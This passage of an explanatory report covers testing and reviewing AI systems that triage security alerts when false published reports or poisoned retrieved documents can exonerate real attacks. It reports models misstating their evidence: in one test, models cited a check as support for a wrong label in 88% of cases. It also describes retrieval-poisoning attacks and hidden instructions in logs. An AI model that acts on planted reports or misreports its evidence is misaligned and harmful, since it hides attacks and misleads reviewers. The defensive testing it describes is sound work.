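The trial's percentages may not apply to the laptop's alert, because a phishing email often contains enough evidence to identify it as phishing. An analyst investigating a four-day-old domain may find little besides the officer's post, so the catch rate could be well below 83% even without the verdict. The size of this effect, known as automation bias, also varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It may vary between people too, since Pekaric (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found that language models made routine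 security decisions more accurate but increased automation bias, especially among less resilient users.

### Sampling closed alerts

A SOC that closes thousands of alerts a day can't review them all again, but it can check a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the model closes 1,000 alerts a day, five of them wrongly, and that reviewers check a random 5%. If they don't see the verdict and catch 83% of the mistakes, they find

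5 × 0.05 × 0.83 ≈ 0.21 a day,

or one about every five days. If they see the verdict and catch 54%, they find one about every seven days.

Neither group of reviewers would stop many attacks. Over 30 days the model would wrongly close 150 alerts, and one group would find about six of them and the other about four. A random sample is more useful for estimating how often the model is wrong than for stopping attacks, but the team needs to know its reviewers' catch rate to make that estimate. If it assumed 83% when the true rate was 54%, it would estimate about 100 wrong closures instead of 150.

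The team can find more mistakes with the same effort by choosing which alerts to check. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 closures rely on a published report that calls an indicator harmless, and two of the five mistakes are among them. Reviewers who check all 40, plus 10 others at random, still do 50 reviews a day. If they catch 83% of the mistakes they review, they find about 1.7 a day, eight times as many as before. The 10 random checks are worth doing because the team can't predict every kind of mistake.

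This requires the system to record which reports each verdict relied on. When a reviewer finds that the officer's post is false, the team can also use this record to reopen every alert that the model closed because of the post.

#### Keeping the verdict hidden

Reviewers who know they are looking at closed alerts can infer that the model called each one benign, even if its verdict is hidden. The team can avoid this by mixing the sample into the ordinary queue. Reviewers decide first and see the model's verdict afterwards. If a reviewer and the model disagree, a second analyst looks at all the evidence, which also filters out some of the false alarms that independent reviewers raise.

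Research outside security supports this order. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, warn that delaying advice can also make people ignore good advice, particularly experienced analysts who distrust AI. This risk matters less for a sample, because the sample's purpose is to get an independent answer.

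Analysts may also prefer dividing alerts between people and automation to working jointly with a model on every alert. Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), and found that they favoured either fully human or fully automated handling over anything in between.

Reviewers who search the web for the laptop's domain may still find the officer's post. Before searching, they should record an answer based only on the organisation's own evidence, as in the policy that runs triage twice.

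### What to show reviewers

Once reviewers do look at the model's work, they need to see where each claim came from. For the laptop's alert, the display might look like this:

| Claim | Source | What the SOC has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop contacted the domain | The SOC's network log | The log entry shows the connection |
| The domain is four days old | Public registration record | A direct lookup gives the same date |
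| No scanner flags the domain | The officer's post | A direct lookup agrees, but this is weak evidence |
| The domain delivers extension updates | The officer's post | Nothing |
| Alerts about the domain are false alarms | The officer's post | Nothing |
| The browser opened the connection | None | Nobody has checked |

A reviewer can quickly see that the innocent explanation depends entirely on one outside author. The last row is just as important because it lists a check the model never made, whose result could contradict that explanation.

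Each row should also link to the original record, because a model can misdescribe evidence it was given. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* reports a test in which models accepted a corrupted label for 307 network connections, although a separate check had pointed to the correct label every time. In 88% of those cases, the model's written reasons cited that check as support for the wrong label. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have thought the check supported the model's answer.

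#### Screenshots in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts treat such evidence in practice. Two of the researchers worked in a university SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 real alerts.

At first, the assistant described its lookups in words, and the analysts hardly used it. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The assistant's share of the SOC's alerts rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, though the researchers and analysts also made other improvements over that time.

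The screenshots showed that the model hadn't invented the results, but they can't show that a page is true. A screenshot might even make the officer's false post more persuasive. A screenshot of an outside report should therefore be labeled with the author, the publication date and whether anyone has confirmed the author's identity.

An analyst caught one error by asking where a suspicious domain had come from. The assistant had named the domain, but it appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup.

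When the analysts overruled the assistant, they almost always chose a less serious verdict. They chose a more serious one on only two alerts, both of which the assistant had called uncertain. The assistant called 38 alerts benign, and the analysts closed all 38 as benign, so the study has no example of a person catching a wrong benign verdict. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently rechecked them, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

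#### Explanations and evidence against the verdict

A fluent explanation can persuade people without helping them check it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 students each triage 16 simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence display and 71% with a short written explanation. Accuracy was 78% when the screen showed what would change the AI's recommendation and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional explanation, but the difference between these two was not significant. The written explanations were the fastest to use, but novices trusted them too much.

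Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends showing evidence against the AI's conclusion, but the experiment didn't test this separately. It also isn't clear how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, so the results don't show which display would best help reviewers notice when the AI wrongly calls an alert benign.

Singh and colleagues left out the recommendation altogether. Their assistant selected relevant information about network activity and showed evidence for and against each possible classification. In a test with 13 people who weren't SOC analysts, accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. Part of the gain may come from the assistant's choice of information. For the laptop's alert, such a display would put the officer's explanation beside the domain's age and, if the logs showed it, the fact that no other machine had contacted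 the domain.

In a simulated SOC run by Malamas and Koutras (2026) for *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, people accepted recommendations more readily when the AI sounded certain. Participants who got correct advice early on often came to accept later advice almost automatically, while an early mistake made others sceptical for the rest of the session. Some participants weren't professional analysts. A cautious design would avoid phrases such as "confirmed benign" when the only support is an outside report.

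Analysts' preferences aren't a safe guide to what to display. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept output from a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The officer's post would give a model that kind of explanation.

### Proposals that still need testing with people

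Some designs for reviewers sound sensible but have little or no evidence from studies with people. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) suggests showing analysts a corrected probability of an attack and a recommendation that reflects how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the display recommends escalation whenever the probability is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

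In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, this cut one classifier's missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised its false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. The simulated analysts always followed a fixed rule, so the improvement comes from the lower threshold, not from how people respond to the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants but haven't run it.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of AI autonomy, each with its own role for human reviewers. The paper illustrates the levels in a simulated SOC, but the simulation doesn't show whether reviewers in those roles would catch a wrong verdict.

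Software could also check the written reasons for closing an alert. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a tool that criticises SOC reports, for instance when one dismisses an alert because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes" without saying how this was confirmed. Its developers want to test it with more participants. The officer's post is full of specific detail, so a tool like this would have to require evidence from the organisation's own records, not just a fuller explanation.

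*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes the experiment that would help most here. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, and researchers would vary whether the analysts saw the model's reasoning, sources and confidence. If some of the cited sources were false reports, the experiment could also show whether citations make analysts check a benign verdict or simply believe it.

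## Testing a triage system against false reports

Jia and colleagues ran the only direct test of a false report, using one post about one domain. A team can't use the result to estimate how often a false report would make its own system close the alert for a real attack, because that rate depends on the model, the documents the model can reach and the policy for closing alerts. Public benchmarks don't measure that rate either, so the team has to run its own test.

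### What existing benchmarks leave out

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. The reports came from CrowdStrike and US government agencies, and the paper mentions no false ones. The questions treat every report as accurate, so a model would lose no marks for believing everything it read. Deason and colleagues leave triage to future work.

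Two other benchmarks, CTIBench and AthenaBench, test threat intelligence skills. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), their tasks include rating vulnerabilities, identifying attackers' techniques and naming the group responsible. None of the listed tasks involves judging whether a report is genuine. SentinelLABS, in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, says that CTIBench never gives a model conflicting evidence to weigh.

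*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) includes hostile evidence. The agents read logs and emails, some with hidden instructions, and each item has a label showing how far to trust it. But the scoring mainly measures overreaction. GPT-5.2 isolated machines or took similar steps in all 40 simulated incidents, and at least one step was wrong in 82.5% of them. An agent loses no points for letting an attack continue, which is the failure a false exonerating report would cause.

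Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark scores the decision to close or escalate an alert. It contains no threat reports, but a team could add some. The original study used only one of eight recorded scenarios, so the other seven could supply new cases.

### Why the test needs the deployed model

Estimating a system's weaknesses from published research would take less work than testing the system. To check how well this works, Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier findings and compared it with gpt-4o-mini in all 48 conditions of their log experiment.

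For classification with a plain prompt, the simulator predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but they never worked. Across all conditions, its predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

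Some of the simulator's predictions were nearly right, such as a 95% success rate for imitated formatting in summaries, when the real rate was 96%. But a team with only the simulator couldn't have known which predictions to trust, and might have spent its time blocking direct orders while false claims of authority got through. The test should therefore use the same model version, prompt, search settings and closing policy as the live system.

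### Setting up the test

1. Copy the triage system, its document collection and a set of logs into a closed environment. Replace web search with a tool that returns only saved pages. Reset case notes, agent memory and suppression rules after each run, so that one run can't influence the next.
2. Invent domains and give each one matching log entries, registration records and reputation results inside the copy.
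3. Choose attack alerts and harmless alerts that involve those domains. Set aside some attack types, and some of the false reports, until all tuning is finished.
4. Run the same alerts with and without a report, changing nothing else.
5. Repeat each run several times, because a model may answer differently the next time.

The false reports must never go on the open web, where other organisations' analysts and models could find them. Gyevnár and colleagues took the same precaution with their poisoned datasets.

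Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" for testing, but a model might recognise one and behave differently. The team can instead register ordinary-looking domains and leave them unused. Realism matters for the rest of the evidence too, because Barnes noticed during development that models were less likely to act when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin.

The comparison needs five conditions:

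| Alert | Documents about the domain | What the condition shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | None | How often the system closes the attack anyway |
| Attack | A false report | How much the report changes the result |
| Attack | A false report and an honest warning | Whether the system uses contradicting evidence |
| Harmless | None | How many reviews the system needs without help |
| Harmless | An honest exonerating report | Whether honest reports still save work |

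For each run, the team should record whether the model read the report. If it read the report in 20% of runs and closed the alert because of it in half of those, the overall failure rate would be 10%. That rate could rise to 50% if a change to the search settings led the model to read the report in every run. Some runs should therefore give the model the report directly.

Holding back some attack types until the end of testing is important because tuning can make a system look much better than it is, as it did in Canale's simulation.

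### Test reports that are too easy to spot

If the false reports in a test differ from the honest ones in ways unrelated to their claims, a defence can pass by spotting those differences. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this problem in research on filters that screen retrieved documents before a model reads them.

Much of that research uses the *PoisonedRAG* attack. Its released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage, so a filter can catch these passages by searching for the question. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted text of this kind. Five others used text that stood out for its length or repetition.

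Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the original *PoisonedRAG* passages and changed nothing else. The search still found 93% of the passages. But their version of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%.

A filter for false reports gives each document a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. One measure of the scores is AUROC, the chance that a random false document scores higher than a random honest one. A filter can have a high AUROC and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

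This happened to Kumar and Sahaym's filter when they padded short false passages with meaningless filler to match the length of honest ones. Its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the false passages. With a new threshold that blocked 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many honest documents the defence blocked at the threshold it used. Without that figure, readers can't distinguish a good filter from one that blocks nearly everything. When the planted passages included a copy of the question, the released TrustRAG filter left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions.

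The study was small, with 40 evaluation questions for each of four collections, and the researchers generated most of the false passages from published templates. The *PoisonedRAG* results are stronger evidence because they use the original attack's text.

A SOC can avoid the same mistake by matching its false and honest test reports for length, layout and level of detail. Both sets should include reports by unfamiliar authors, or a system could pass by rejecting every such report. If a simple rule such as "flag the shorter reports" separates the two sets, the team needs better test reports.

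The team should also lock its alert thresholds before the final test. Canale set thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them unchanged to seven others. The best detectors found about as many attacks as before, but each exceeded its limit of ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven periods.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Change in verdict | Attack alerts closed only when the false report is present, minus those closed only when it is absent |
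| Lost cases | Detected attacks with no open alert left, with and without the false report |
| Honest reports wrongly discounted | Harmless alerts that stay open even though an honest report explains them and the system could have confirmed the explanation |
| Extra reviews | Additional alerts that reach analysts after the team adds a defence |

The first measure subtracts changes in the opposite direction because some verdicts change by chance. Canale found that Gemini 4 could give different answers to the same alert even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, while Gemini 3.1 flash-lite repeated all 169 of its verdicts.

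Suppose the team triages 100 attack alerts twice, once with a false report and once without, and 22 verdicts differ. If adding the report changes 17 alerts from open to closed and five from closed to open, the system closes 12 more alerts overall. If the report had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of 17 or more closures among the 22 changes would be less than 1%.

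The team should count changed verdicts to measure how strongly the report influences the model, and lost cases to measure how often that influence hides an attack.

The last two measures show what a defence costs, including how many reviews a policy adds if it never lets outside text lower suspicion.

#### Scoring summaries

If the model writes summaries, counting how many contain the word "benign" will miss most failures, because a summary can fail simply by leaving out the attack, as many did in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

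The team can instead list the facts that each summary must include. For the laptop's alert, the summary should state that the domain is four days old, that the only source calling it harmless is an unknown author, and that nobody has confirmed that claim. A summary that leaves out any of these facts fails, even if it gives no verdict.

Correct verdicts need checking too, because a model can reach one for a bad reason. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate incidents, the scorer assumes there was no security activity unless the agent found concrete evidence beyond the alert itself. A SOC could adapt the rule by giving no credit for a benign verdict, even a correct one, unless the agent found evidence beyond the report.

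A language model can do some of this scoring, but people should check a sample of its scores. SentinelLABS reviewed four security benchmarks and found that all of them used language models to write questions or grade answers. It praised one, CyberSecEval 3, for comparing its model's ratings with human ratings.

### How many attacks to test

A test with no lost cases doesn't show that the true loss rate is zero. If the system loses a share p of attacks, the chance of seeing no losses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

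p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Canale's adaptive attacker caused no losses in seven attempts against the complete pipeline, but with so few trials, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 35%.

| Attacks lost | True loss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 35% |
| 0 of 25 | 11% |
| 4 of 23 | 35% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% |
| 0 of 149 | 2% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% |

The second and third rows show Canale's results for Gemini 4 before and after the design was finalized. A true loss rate between 6% and 11% would be compatible with both results, even though they look very different. The later losses may therefore be partly due to chance as well as to unfamiliar attack types.

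For example, a team would need 149 attacks with no losses to show that its system loses fewer than 2% of attacks. If the system lost one, the team would need 236. A small team may not manage that many. Twenty attacks can still reveal serious weaknesses, but a system that loses none of the 20 could still have a 14% loss rate, so that result isn't a good reason to let the model close more alerts.

These calculations require separate attacks. Running one attack 25 times shows how consistently the system handles that attack, but it counts as one case. Using the same false report for 25 attacks also gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the system may have recognised something odd about that report. The bound applies only to attacks and reports like those in the test, so the team should give separate results for the types it set aside.

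### Failures in live operation and when to retest

The team will usually discover a successful false report only later. An analyst investigating another alert on the laptop might find the closed one. A reputation service might start flagging the domain, or an honest researcher might dispute the officer's post.

Software can check for some of these signs automatically. For example, after the model closes an alert partly because of a report that exonerates a domain, the software could look up the domain again every day for a month and reopen the alert if a vendor flags the domain. It could also warn the team when many closures suddenly depend on one new author, or when fewer alerts reach analysts after the team adds a new source. A useful new source could have the same effect, so the team would need to check a sample of the closures.

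Thresholds need monitoring even if the model hasn't changed. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tested it on files from the next 11 months. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

The team should repeat the full test after any change to the model, prompt, search settings, sources or closing policy. A vendor may update a hosted model without the customer doing anything, so the team should also retest regularly, perhaps every three months.

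A smaller test can run every night. Canale's version generates new simulated attacks and compares the results with those of ten earlier runs. The test fails if any measure is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over those runs. Canale reports one new run, in which every measure passed.

That rule is better at catching sudden failures than gradual ones. One detector's reference result was a detection rate of 76%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. If the 4 points are one standard deviation, the rate could fall to 64% without failing the test, so the team should also watch the trend over several weeks.

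When a false report gets through, the team should add it and the attack it hid to the closed collection, so that later tests include them. Once the team has used that case to improve the system, the case is no longer unseen, so the next full test will need new reports and attacks.
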